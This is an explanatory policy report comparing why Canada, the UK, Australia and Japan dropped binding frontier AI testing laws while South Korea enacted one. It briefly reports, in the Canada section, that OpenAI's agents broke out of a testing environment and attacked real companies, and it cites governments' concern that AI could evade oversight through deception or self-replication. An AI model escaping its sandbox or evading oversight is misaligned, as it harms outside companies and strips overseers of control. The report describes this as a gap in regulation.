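# Why Canada, the UK, Australia and Japan held back from binding frontier AI testing duties after 2024

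## What a binding testing duty is, and how to tell choice from chill

A binding testing duty is a legal obligation on the developer of an AI model to assess the model's risks, or let others assess them, with a penalty for failing to do so. The duties discussed here concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In 2024 the governments of Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and South Korea were considering laws that would impose such duties.

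Of the five countries, only South Korea went ahead with binding duties. Article 32 of its AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce those models' risks. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act never became law, and the UK government did not introduce the bill it had promised. Australia dropped its mandatory guardrails, ten legal duties for high-risk AI that its government had proposed in September 2024. Japan passed a law in May 2025, but it carries no penalties. The retreat may be temporary, because in November 2026 Australia and Japan announced plans for binding duties, although neither plan had become law by 4 December.

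All five countries are middle powers, which here means democracies with real economic and diplomatic weight that depend on frontier models built mostly elsewhere. The United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight, according to figures from South Korea's science ministry reported in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Countries that depend on foreign models can lose access to them. Brookings reports that in June 2026 a US export-control directive required the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the controls ended.

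A government that relies on foreign AI models has a reason to want them tested and a reason not to annoy their suppliers. The four that held back may have decided that binding duties were a bad idea, or they may have wanted the duties but feared the consequences. Better evidence of danger should sway a government that rejected the duties on their merits, but one that feared the consequences may already have had enough evidence.

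### What the tests do and who runs them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do serious harm, or help someone do it, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or building a weapon. For example, testers might build a sealed copy of a small company's computer network, leave a known weakness in it, and ask the model to reach a protected file. They would repeat the exercise many times, count the successes and note how much human help the model needed. Then they would compare the result with a threshold the developer set beforehand.

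A threshold connects a test to a decision. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared developers' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Every policy it studied used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and called for stronger security and safeguards as a model approached one.

A model that succeeds at such a test has the capability, but one that fails might have done better with better prompting or tools. So it matters who does the testing and how much access they have. The developer has the most access but also a commercial interest in the outcome. An outside contractor has no product to sell but works on terms the developer agrees to. The third possible tester is a safety institute, a government body that evaluates AI models but usually has no legal power to demand access.

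Outside testers most want access to a model before its release, known as pre-deployment access. The reason is clearest for models whose developers let anyone download the trained parameters. As Haggard and McKinney (2026) point out in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*, anyone can copy such a model and strip out its safety training, and nobody can recall it.

### How binding a duty can be

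Governments can ask for testing with very different degrees of force. From weakest to strongest:

1. **Public promise:** the developer announces that it will test or give access, and no court or regulator can hold it to that.
2. **Agreement with a safety institute:** the developer and the institute settle terms for access, which the developer remains free to refuse.
3. **Law without penalties:** a statute sets out what the state expects, and officials rely on persuasion and publicity.
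4. **Law requiring the developer's own assessment:** the developer must assess its model, and a regulator can punish it for not doing so.
5. **Law requiring independent assessment:** someone outside the developer's control must examine the model.
6. **Power to stop a release:** a regulator can keep a model off the market.

A binding testing duty begins at step four. Below that are voluntary commitments, which are the first step, and soft law, meaning guidance and codes that a state expects developers to follow but does not enforce with penalties. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) draws much the same distinction between soft and hard law, and defines hard law as government rules whose breach can bring a fine or an order to cease activity. It puts the UK's "pro-innovation approach" at one end of the range and the European Union's AI Act at the other, and treats Canada's bill as a binding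 framework. It also warns that people who hear both soft and hard law called "regulation" may believe the law protects them when it does not.

Japan's act is hard to classify because it is a statute that works much like soft law. According to Haggard and McKinney, it sets national objectives and creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, but imposes no obligations on developers. Simpson, in *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, adds that the government may publish the names of companies that use AI to violate human rights. That publicity can hurt a company, but it is not a penalty for failing to test, so the act belongs at step three.

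A law at step four or above also has to identify the models it covers. Some laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) performed in training a model. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but a developer knows the figure before anyone tests the model.

The scale ranks only legal force. A well-staffed institute working with willing developers may examine a model more thoroughly at step two than a developer would by filling in a compulsory form at step four. Anyone who defends the voluntary route on principle has to rely on that possibility and on developers continuing to cooperate.

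### Where the five countries stood at the end of 2024

The governments started from the same public position. In November 2023 they all attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). The declaration gives frontier developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. The signatories also agreed to consider "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation and accepted that national approaches might differ, so a government could later cite the declaration to support or oppose a testing law.

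A smaller group, again including all five, went further on the summit's second day. Its conclusions, which the UK Government published as *Safety Testing* (2023), called for testing models for potentially harmful capabilities before and after deployment. Governments recognised that they had an increasing role in ensuring that external evaluations happen, but specifically for models "developed within their countries". That wording gives the US government the leading role in testing most frontier models. Countries where people only use the models remained responsible for protecting their citizens but had no stated right to examine the models. The UK also launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

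At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, which AGORA archives as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is explicitly voluntary. The companies undertook to assess risks before deployment, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each was to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. The wording on outside testing is looser. Companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to them.

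Some of those involved in the voluntary commitment expected law to follow. In the UK Government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to the developer xAI, said the commitment helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

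Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union, including the five, then signed a statement that appears in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They recognised their role in establishing frameworks to manage frontier risks in their own jurisdictions. They also said they were worried that frontier AI could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight through deception or self-replication. Japan, Canada and South Korea opened safety institutes during 2024, but Australia did not.

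By the end of that year, the four governments that later held back had put their concern on record, and companies had promised to test. It is hard to argue that the governments had never accepted the problem, but they had not promised one another to legislate.

### Where the idea of regulatory chill comes from

Regulatory chill occurs when fear of retaliation or lost investment stops a government from adopting a rule it would otherwise have adopted. A principled choice here means rejecting a rule on its merits, as the government would have done without outside pressure. The two are hard to tell apart mainly because both definitions depend on what the government would have done in different circumstances.

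The idea of chill comes from research on trade and investment. *Do countries fail to raise environmental standards?* (Neumayer, 2001) applies it to governments that don't raise environmental standards because they fear capital flight. One of its cases is the carbon and energy tax that the European Commission proposed in 1992. The proposal's first article made the tax conditional on similar measures in other rich countries. The United States was unlikely to adopt any, and eight years later Europe still had no such tax. Neumayer expected chill to be worst where many countries share the benefit of a rule. Frontier testing looks like that kind of rule. A Canadian test of an American model could protect users everywhere, but Canada alone would risk losing the developer's investment.

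Later research focused on investor-state dispute settlement, the system that lets foreign investors claim compensation from a government before a private tribunal. Tienhaara (2017), in *Regulatory Chill in a Warming World*, describes several ways this system may hold back regulation. An investor may threaten a claim over a particular proposal. Officials may avoid disputes by habit, before they have drafted anything. A claim against one country may also lead others to delay their own regulation.

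New Zealand's tobacco policy is the standard example of waiting. In February 2013 the government announced that it would legislate for plain cigarette packets, while Australia faced international legal challenges over the same policy. According to a cabinet minute published by the New Zealand Ministry of Health (2024), enactment could, if necessary, wait "until the Australian cases conclude". The responsible minister said much the same publicly, in a statement that a Southeast Asian anti-smoking alliance reproduced as *Government moves forward with plain packaging of tobacco products*. Australia defeated the investor claim by the tobacco company Philip Morris in 2015, and New Zealand passed its law in September 2016 (Berge and Berger, 2019, *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill?*).

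Few cases are this well documented, and even this one can be read more charitably. The prime minister, John Key, called it prudent to wait, as RNZ reported in *Govt confirms plan to legislate for plain packaging* (2013). Berge and Berger likewise suggest that some chill may be "sound risk management". In their conference draft, they compared 855 investor claims against 112 countries between 1990 and 2017 with those countries' environmental regulation, and found no overall chilling effect. They did find one from pending claims in states with high regulatory capacity, which they had expected because such states vet proposals more carefully. Canada, the UK, Australia and Japan are presumably closer to that group than to the rest.

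Research on Canada is divided. Cote (2018), in *A chilling effect?*, argues that Canadian regulators are generally unaware of investment treaties and rarely take them into account. Gus Van Harten and Dayna Nadine Scott, two law professors, interviewed 51 policy insiders, mostly about Ontario, and concluded in IISD's *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals* that ministries had changed how they vet proposals. Tienhaara thinks both findings can be true, since ordinary regulators may not know about the treaties while government lawyers screen proposals for risk. Ministers can also be sincere but mistaken when they deny any legal chill. A former adviser to the Ontario cabinet told Van Harten and Scott that the average minister would probably deny it, having never seen such a decision reach their desk.

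In AI policy, governments would more likely fear a tariff, a restriction on access or a cancelled investment than a tribunal's award. The evidence is thinner as a result, because there is no register of claims to count.

### What each explanation would lead one to expect

Nobody can observe the law that a government did not pass. The two explanations do, however, imply different things about the decisions around it.

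| | If it was a principled choice | If it was regulatory chill |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Plans change after a consultation, a review or new evidence | Plans change after a threat, or after a powerful country changes its position |
| Reasons | Internal papers give the same reasons as public speeches | Internal papers discuss retaliation or lost investment that speeches leave out |
| Substitutes | The government pays for another route to the same protection and checks that it works | The government offers little, or something chosen mainly because it offends nobody |
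| Later behaviour | Policy follows the evidence about risk, even under steady pressure | Policy revives when pressure eases, even if the risk is unchanged |

Internal government papers would be the best evidence of chill, but they are the least likely to become public. Tienhaara notes that officials are understandably reluctant to admit that they dropped a good measure out of fear, so a lack of such papers is only weak evidence against chill. The timing of a decision is easier to establish, but it can mislead. Elections and changes of minister may fall in the same months as a foreign threat, and habitually cautious officials can hold back without any threat.

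A government's later behaviour is most informative when pressure and risk change separately. If it revives its bill after the pressure has gone, with no new evidence of danger, chill is the natural explanation. A revival after alarming new evidence is more ambiguous, because the government could have opposed the bill on its merits and then changed its mind, or it could have feared retaliation and then come to fear the models more. Van Harten and Scott's interviewees described something like the second case in Ontario, where political commitment and strong public support led the government to adopt a pesticide ban in 2008 despite the risk of an investor claim.

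Several other observations fit both choice and chill. Ministers who talk about growth may mean it, or may be describing a fear in more respectable terms. Milsom, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *International investment liberalization, transnational corporations and NCD prevention policy non-decisions*, reviewed 89 sources on tobacco, alcohol and processed food and found cases suggesting that governments voluntarily hold back from regulating to attract foreign investment. Such a government has made a choice on the merits if it thinks the rule's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, but it has been chilled if it wants the rule and gives it up to avoid losing investors, even if nobody made a threat.

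Voluntary substitutes are ambiguous too. A government might fund a safety institute because it believes in cooperation, or because it is afraid to legislate but wants to do something. Milsom and colleagues recount how British American Tobacco delayed completing an investment in Uzbekistan in the 1990s until its own voluntary advertising code had replaced proposed restrictions. The existence of a voluntary scheme is therefore weak evidence of either choice or chill unless we also know something about who wanted it and what it achieved.

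A government that waits for other countries to move first may be coordinating sensibly, or it may be afraid to act alone. Some bills fail for unrelated reasons, such as parliament running out of time or a new minister having other priorities.

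## The draft laws, and what replaced them in four countries

The four governments gave up their plans at different stages. Canada had put a detailed bill before Parliament, the UK had announced a bill but never published it, and Australia had issued a consultation paper. Japan's strictest draft came from a team inside the ruling party. The plans also differed in what developers would have had to test.

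### Canada: a bill that died in committee

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of Bill C-27, which the Canadian government introduced in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Gowling WLG's *Guide to AIDA*, the act would have applied to anyone who designed, developed, supplied or managed an AI system in the course of international or interprovincial trade. They would have had to work out whether their system was "high-impact". McCarthy Tétrault's *The Dawn of AI Law* explains that if it was, they would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm or biased output, and monitor whether their measures worked. The bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations and had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

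The bill passed its second reading and went to the House of Commons industry committee in April 2023, as Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023) records. That November, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the committee a long set of amendments. The accompanying guide from the federal industry department (ISED, 2023) listed seven classes of high-impact use: employment, access to services, biometrics, content moderation, health care, courts and policing. None concerned weapons or cyberattacks. Frontier models fell under a new category, general-purpose systems, defined as those designed for use in many fields, including ones their developers had not thought of. The definition had no compute threshold, so it covered modest models as well as the most capable ones, although regulations could have treated them differently.

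Section 7 of the amended act set out what a supplier would have had to do before releasing a general-purpose system for the first time:

1. Follow the regulations on the data used to develop it.
2. Assess the adverse impacts of any reasonably foreseeable use.
3. Establish measures to assess and reduce the resulting risks of harm or biased output.
4. Test whether the measures that reduce those risks work.
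5. Include whatever features for human oversight the regulations prescribed.
6. Write a plain-language description of the system's capabilities, limitations and risks.
7. Make best efforts to ensure that the public can recognise its output as AI-generated.
8. Take any further measures that regulations prescribed.
9. Have a qualified third party assess compliance with all of this.

The fourth duty is the only one that uses the word "tests", and those tests are of the safeguards. A developer might have checked, for example, that its model refused to write malicious code. A dangerous-capability evaluation would also test whether the model could write the code if someone got round the refusal. The second duty might have required such an evaluation, since a cyberattack is a foreseeable use of a capable model, but the text left the method to regulations that nobody wrote. ISED's explanation of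 why general-purpose systems needed their own duties suggests that it had a different risk in mind. Its example of a society-wide risk was synthetic content that people cannot detect, and the disinformation that could follow.

The amended act was therefore a general risk-management law, with room to add dangerous-capability evaluation later. Its provisions for outside checking were strong for their time. It would have required assessment by a third party, which puts it at step five on the scale of legal force. However, suppliers would not have needed government approval for a release, and would only have had to keep records showing that they had complied.

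A new AI and Data Commissioner could later have ordered an audit if there were reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the rules or was likely to, and could have made the company pay for an independent auditor. During an audit, the commissioner could have entered premises, copied data and tested the model directly. The minister could have ordered a company to withdraw a general-purpose system that posed a risk of imminent and serious harm. The bill as introduced set fines of up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever was greater, for breaching the main duties, and up to C$25 million or 5 per cent for the most serious offences.

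Canada imports most of its frontier models, so the amendments would have extended the act to foreign developers that supplied the Canadian market. If there were reasonable grounds to believe that a developer had skipped one of the section 7 duties, the company operating the system would have had to ensure that it was carried out. A Canadian business could not have assumed that an American supplier had complied just because the supplier said nothing. This would have given the regulator a company it could hold responsible, but it might also have shifted the cost of compliance to companies with little access to the model.

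Canada's draft law also left a gap before a model's release. ISED explained that companies would not need to show compliance during research and development. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* recounts that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked real companies. A law whose duties begin when a product reaches the market would probably not have covered that test.

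The bill was already in trouble at home when Champagne proposed his amendments. ISED acknowledged that stakeholders and parliamentarians wanted more clarity. Some also feared a conflict of interest, because the minister who would enforce the act was also responsible for promoting the industry. The amendments moved investigations to the commissioner but kept the commissioner inside the department. Champagne told the committee that passing the act at once was "pivotal", partly because uncertainty would put off investors.

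The committee had not finished its work when Justin Trudeau announced in January 2025 that he would resign as prime minister. Parliament was prorogued at the same time, and Bill C-27 lapsed as a result, as KYE Protocol's *AIDA — Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* notes. Parliament had not voted the bill down. A new Liberal government could have reintroduced the act after the April 2025 election but did not, which is more telling than the lapse.

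On 4 June 2026, ISED released the failed act's successor policy, *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), subtitled "AI for All". The Cultural Policy Hub's *Canada’s National AI Strategy* describes it as an attempt to fill gaps left by the act and by an older research strategy. Much of it is about adoption, and ISED's *Overview of Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists skills, business use and Canadian-controlled infrastructure among the strategy's aims. The first of its six pillars, protecting Canadians, relies on new privacy and online safety laws, according to DWW's *AI for All*.

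Bills on both subjects followed within two weeks. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, affects AI developers most directly. It would require companies that run chatbots to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour, and to be open about when they report a user in crisis, according to Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026). An independent Digital Safety Commission would enforce these duties. Bill C-36, on privacy, would require organisations to be transparent about significant automated decisions, according to Narcity's *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*.

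The chatbot duties are binding. Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance* gives the maximum administrative penalty as C$10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater, the same as the earlier act's lower tier of fines. But the duties apply only to chatbots that are open to the public, converse in a human-like way and can simulate a sustained relationship with a user. The chatbot must also have enough users or be designated by the cabinet. A frontier model sold to businesses as a programming tool might meet neither the conversation condition nor the relationship condition, however good it was at finding security flaws.

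Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill "an important first step" in paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), but said its effectiveness would depend on the details. The bill was still moving slowly that autumn. The government tabled a statement on the bill's compatibility with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms on 19 October, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026).

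Bill C-34 weakens the case for regulatory chill in Canada, because a government too afraid to regulate American technology companies would be unlikely to propose fining them a share of their worldwide revenue. But child safety has wide public support, and ministers might risk a dispute with Washington over it that they would avoid over model testing. The bill is therefore good evidence that Canada had not given up on binding law by mid-2026, but weaker evidence about why it did not revive the testing duties.

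### The United Kingdom: a promise without a text

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). Later that month, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative programme, committed the new government only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The government's list of planned bills did not include one on AI.

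Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, was more definite in November 2024, when he told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within the next year. The law would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the AI Safety Institute, then part of his department, into a separate body with more independence from ministers.

There is no draft to check these statements against, but they indicate roughly what the law would have done. It would have applied to a few companies, chosen for the power of their models. The institute already tested for dangerous capabilities under the existing agreements, so making those agreements binding would have turned at least some of that testing into a legal duty. If developers had been obliged to give the institute access, the UK would have moved from step two to step five. In his remarks, Kyle did not say what would happen to a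 company that refused, or whether a bad test result could stop a release.

Kyle's year ended in November 2025 with no bill. In the December LabourList article, a supporter of regulation blamed "competing priorities". The same month, more than 100 parliamentarians backed a campaign for tighter rules, which urged Prime Minister Keir Starmer to resist American pressure. The technology department replied that AI was already regulated, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. By the time Starmer left office in July 2026, the plan for compulsory testing had lapsed without a consultation on a draft or a vote in Parliament.

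In his first week as prime minister, Andy Burnham abolished the department that would have drafted the bill and moved several AI policy functions into a new department at the centre of government, according to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026). He also invited the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to attend cabinet. These changes raised the status of AI policy, but Mondaq's review of UK lawmaking that September found no movement on a bill under Burnham.

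The UK instead relies on the voluntary arrangement that Kyle wanted to make compulsory. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agree to give the institute early access to their models, and regulators such as Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office apply existing law to how people use AI. In August 2026, Narayan said ministers would consider legislation if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. A model has no users before its release, so regulating use does little at the stage that matters most for testing, and the voluntary agreements have to cover that stage alone.

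By October Narayan was giving a stranger reason for not having a bill. He argued that Britain lacked the power supply and data centres to build superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability), and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) put the copyright claim to John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, who said the minister was "overstating the position". Developers can train on material they own or have licensed, and those who use other material usually risk a civil claim rather than prosecution.

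Even a strict copyright law would be a poor substitute for a testing duty. It can influence where a company trains its model, but British customers can still use one trained abroad. For example, in Getty Images v Stability AI, which Breese also discusses, Getty dropped its claim about the training of an image generator after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in the UK.

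Some backbenchers went further than the government had ever planned to. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, which it would define by whether a system could seriously damage the country's security. Such a ban would need dangerous-capability evaluation, because somebody would have to test a system to know whether it met that definition. The bill was unlikely to get far without government support, according to Mondaq. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that at the end of November Burnham was seeking an agreement among the G20 countries, with independent verification among his principles. The domestic bill remained unpublished.

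### Australia: ten duties that stayed on paper

Australia's plan was broader than Britain's and much better documented. In September 2024 the industry department published a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, and gave the public until early October to respond. The ten guardrails would have applied to organisations that develop or deploy AI systems. They covered accountability, risk management, data, testing, human oversight, telling users when AI is involved, ways to challenge its decisions, sharing information with other companies in the supply chain, record-keeping and proof of compliance.

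The fourth guardrail would have required organisations to test the performance of models and systems before release, and to monitor systems after deployment. Performance is a broad term, and for a system that sorts job applications, the obvious test is whether it ranks people accurately and fairly. The headline wording of the ten guardrails does not mention dangerous capabilities, so whether developers had to test for them would have depended on how the eventual law defined adequate testing.

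The paper defined high-risk AI in two ways. The first was based on a system's intended use and its effects on people's rights, health, safety and legal position, and on society more widely. The second covered advanced general-purpose models, on the reasoning that nobody can foresee everything people will do with them. A frontier developer could therefore have fallen under all ten guardrails without intending its model for any particular use. The department asked respondents whether this should apply to every general-purpose model or only to those above a threshold, and mentioned training compute as one possible measure.

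The tenth guardrail would have required organisations to undergo a conformity assessment, a formal examination of whether a product meets the rules. The developer, a third party or a government body might have carried out the assessment, and Australia would have ended up at step four or step five depending on which the law required. The paper did not settle the penalties either. It offered three legal routes: changing existing laws one by one, passing a framework law to amend them together, or writing a new AI act that applied across the economy.

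The department also recognised that most highly capable general-purpose models came from abroad, and wanted Australian rules to fit with those of other countries. That was sensible for a small market, since foreign developers can comply more easily with a familiar test than with a special Australian one. But it also meant that if larger markets chose not to require tests, alignment would become a reason for Australia not to require them either.

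On the day it published the proposals, the government issued a voluntary safety standard whose first nine guardrails closely matched the compulsory ones. Companies could follow the standard to prepare for the law. The law was never enacted, and in October 2025 new voluntary guidance condensed the standard into six practices.

Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 ended the work on mandatory guardrails. The country would instead rely on its existing, technology-neutral laws and the regulators that already enforced them, with no separate AI act. The plan also confirmed A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute to test advanced systems and advise ministers and regulators. The institute could examine a frontier model and publish its concerns, but the plan gave it no power to make developers hand models over.

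This was a clearer decision than Canada's or Britain's. The government asked the public about specific duties, considered the matter for more than a year, and then published a different policy. That sequence is reasonably consistent with a principled choice, but a government worried about investment could have done the same.

### Japan: from a party draft to a promotion act

The strictest Japanese proposal came from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party rather than the government. In February 2024 the party's AI project team circulated an outline for a "basic law for the promotion of responsible AI". The government would have designated certain developers of large foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built, and only those developers would have had special duties. The outline was therefore much narrower in scope than the Canadian or Australian plans.

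Designated developers would have had to verify the safety of AI in especially high-risk areas, including by red-teaming, in which testers attack a model or try to make it misbehave. They would also have had to share information about risks with the government and other companies, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Other duties would have been to tell users when content was AI-generated, publish their models' capabilities and limits, and prioritize research on social risks. Most of these duties closely followed the voluntary commitments that leading American developers had made to the White House in July 2023, but the Japanese team proposed to make them legally binding.

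Under the outline, developers would have reported on their compliance to the government, which could have imposed financial or criminal penalties. Industry would have had a large part in writing the detailed standards, a form of co-regulation in which the law sets the duty and companies work out how to meet it. Co-regulation can keep up with a fast-moving technology, but it can also let companies decide how demanding their own tests should be.

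Of the four countries' documents, this outline came closest to requiring dangerous-capability evaluation. Red-teaming in high-risk areas could have included such tests, but much would have depended on which areas counted as high-risk, and the outline set no capability thresholds.

Japan's government set up an expert group in 2024 to consider what legislation the country needed, and the cabinet approved a much softer bill in February 2025. Parliament passed it that May. As its full title suggests, the act is mostly about promoting the research, development and use of AI-related technologies. It provides for a national AI plan, and businesses are expected to cooperate with government measures. The state can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests, then give guidance and advice.

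The investigation power comes closest in the act to outside scrutiny of a model. It targets harm that has come to light, so it mostly applies after release, and the government cannot fine a company that declines to help. The act has no equivalent of the party outline's designated group of developers, and it does not require red-teaming.

### How far "retreat" fits

| | Canada | United Kingdom | Australia | Japan |
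|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Furthest stage** | Government bill in committee | Announced bill, never published | Public consultation | Ruling-party outline |
| **Developers covered** | Suppliers of any general-purpose system in the market | A handful with the most powerful models | Developers of high-risk AI, including advanced general-purpose models | Designated developers of large foundation models |
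| **Main assessment** | Foreseeable harms, and whether safeguards work, before release | Probably the institute's existing tests, before release | Performance before release, then monitoring | Safety in high-risk areas, including red-teaming |
| **Checked by** | Qualified third party, with audits by a commissioner | Probably the safety institute | Developer, third party or government body | Government, through developers' reports |
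| **Sanction** | Fines and orders to withdraw a system | Never stated | Left to the eventual law | Financial or criminal penalties |
| **Dangerous-capability evaluation** | Possible through regulations | Likely | Left open | Closest to an explicit duty |
| **Replacement** | "AI for All", and a bill that covers chatbots | Voluntary access and existing regulators | Existing laws and a safety institute | AI Promotion Act, without penalties |
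| **What happened** | A bill lost | A promise unkept | A proposal withdrawn | A softer law chosen |

"Retreat" fits the UK best, because the governing party had promised voters binding rules, a minister had given a date, and the policy was specifically about frontier models. Ministers never said they had changed their minds about the principle, and in August 2026 Narayan was still keeping legislation as an option.

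"Retreat" describes Australia nearly as well as the UK, though a consultation paper commits a government to less than a manifesto does. Canada's bill failed because of a change of prime minister and an unfinished committee stage, so the retreat there was the later decision not to bring the testing duties back. The word is only partly accurate for Japan. Part of the ruling party wanted penalties, but the government never adopted that group's outline, and the law that passed gave the state a larger role in AI than it had before.

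None of the four governments put before its parliament a clause that explicitly required developers to test for dangerous capabilities. The Canadian and Australian plans were mainly about managing risk in general, and much of the argument over them concerned everyday uses such as hiring and health care. A minister could have dropped either plan because it was too broad or vague, without having a view on whether frontier models should be tested for their ability to help with biological weapons. This weakens any claim that all four governments rejected frontier testing on principle. It also weakens the claim that all four gave it up out of fear, because frontier testing was at most a small part of the Canadian and Australian plans.

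## What South Korea's law requires and why it passed

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers the largest AI models, but most of the act is about other things. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the act's purpose as protecting human rights and dignity and improving the quality of life "while strengthening national competitiveness".

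The act gives companies duties in three areas. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users about it and label its output. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, which can seriously affect people in listed fields such as health care, hiring and lending, must manage its risks and have people supervise it. The third area, covered by Article 32, is what the science ministry calls high-performance AI, which roughly means frontier models. One system can fall into more than one area.

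### What a developer has to do

Under Article 32, a developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout its AI's life cycle. It must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of both to the Minister of Science and ICT. These duties still applied in November 2026, according to *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026).

The statute leaves the method to the ministry, which released guidelines on the day the act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* (2026). As Eichen, in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, explains them, the guidelines expect a developer to:

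1. Identify risks such as misuse, security weaknesses, bias and errors, using research, past incidents and red-team testing.
2. Judge each risk by factors such as its severity, likelihood and frequency, and how manageable it is.
3. Decide which risks to tackle first and choose measures against them, with stricter approval for the higher risks.
4. Repeat the assessment to check that the measures worked.

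The developer must document its assessments and update them every quarter. If red-teamers found that a model could write working malicious code, for example, the developer would estimate how much damage the code could do and how likely anyone is to use it, add a safeguard, and test the model again. This comes closer to dangerous-capability evaluation than the Canadian or Australian plans did, because the guidelines name red-teaming as a way to look for misuse. But Eichen mentions no level of capability at which a developer would have to withhold a model.

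The guidelines also set deadlines for reporting safety incidents, which include harmful output, leaks of personal information and loss of control over a system. A developer must tell the ministry within 24 hours of learning of an incident. It must then report on its initial response within seven days and on the outcome within 15.

The law does not require independent testing. Under the guidelines, risk assessors should be independent of the development, business and marketing teams, but they can all work for the developer. This puts South Korea at step four on the scale of legal force, below the third-party assessment in Canada's amended bill. The act gives the country's AI Safety Institute a legal basis. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, from the technology think tank ITIF, lists the institute's tasks as analysing risks, developing evaluation standards and cooperating internationally.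 ITIF wants parliament to amend the act so that the institute can evaluate AI systems after deployment, which suggests that the current text does not clearly authorise this.

A developer also does not need the ministry's approval before releasing a model. Eichen says the developer must file an assessment within three months of determining whether the model is covered, and again within one month if a change increases the risk or new risks come to light. The ministry could therefore receive the first assessment after the public has started using the model.

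The guidelines are not legally binding. In 2026 the ministry drafted a notice that would make much of this detail binding, but it was still a draft in late August. Until it is final, developers have a legal duty to assess risks but no binding instructions on how to do it.

### Which models are covered

The act's enforcement decree, which the government wrote after the vote, limits Article 32 to AI that meets three conditions. The Seoul law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) sets them out, and all three must be met:

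- the developer used at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative compute to train it;
- it uses state-of-the-art technology;
- it risks having a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

The compute figure counts total operations, although some English summaries wrongly give it as operations per second. The ministry chose it with American thresholds in mind. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so applying the test to real models requires outside estimates, which are about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4.

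| Condition | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **At least 10^26 FLOP** | No: about a fifth of the threshold | Yes: about five times the threshold |
| **State-of-the-art technology** | Yes, when released | Probably, when released |
| **Risk of broad and serious effect** | Arguable | Likely, but a matter of judgement |
| **Covered by Article 32?** | No | Probably |

GPT-4 was among the most capable models when OpenAI released it in 2023, but the compute condition alone would have exempted it. Grok 4's estimated compute is so far above the threshold that even a large error in the estimate would not change the result. Its developer could still dispute whether it meets the other two conditions, since neither has a numerical threshold. Whether a model meets the technology condition can also change over time, because a model that is state of the art one year may be ordinary two years later.

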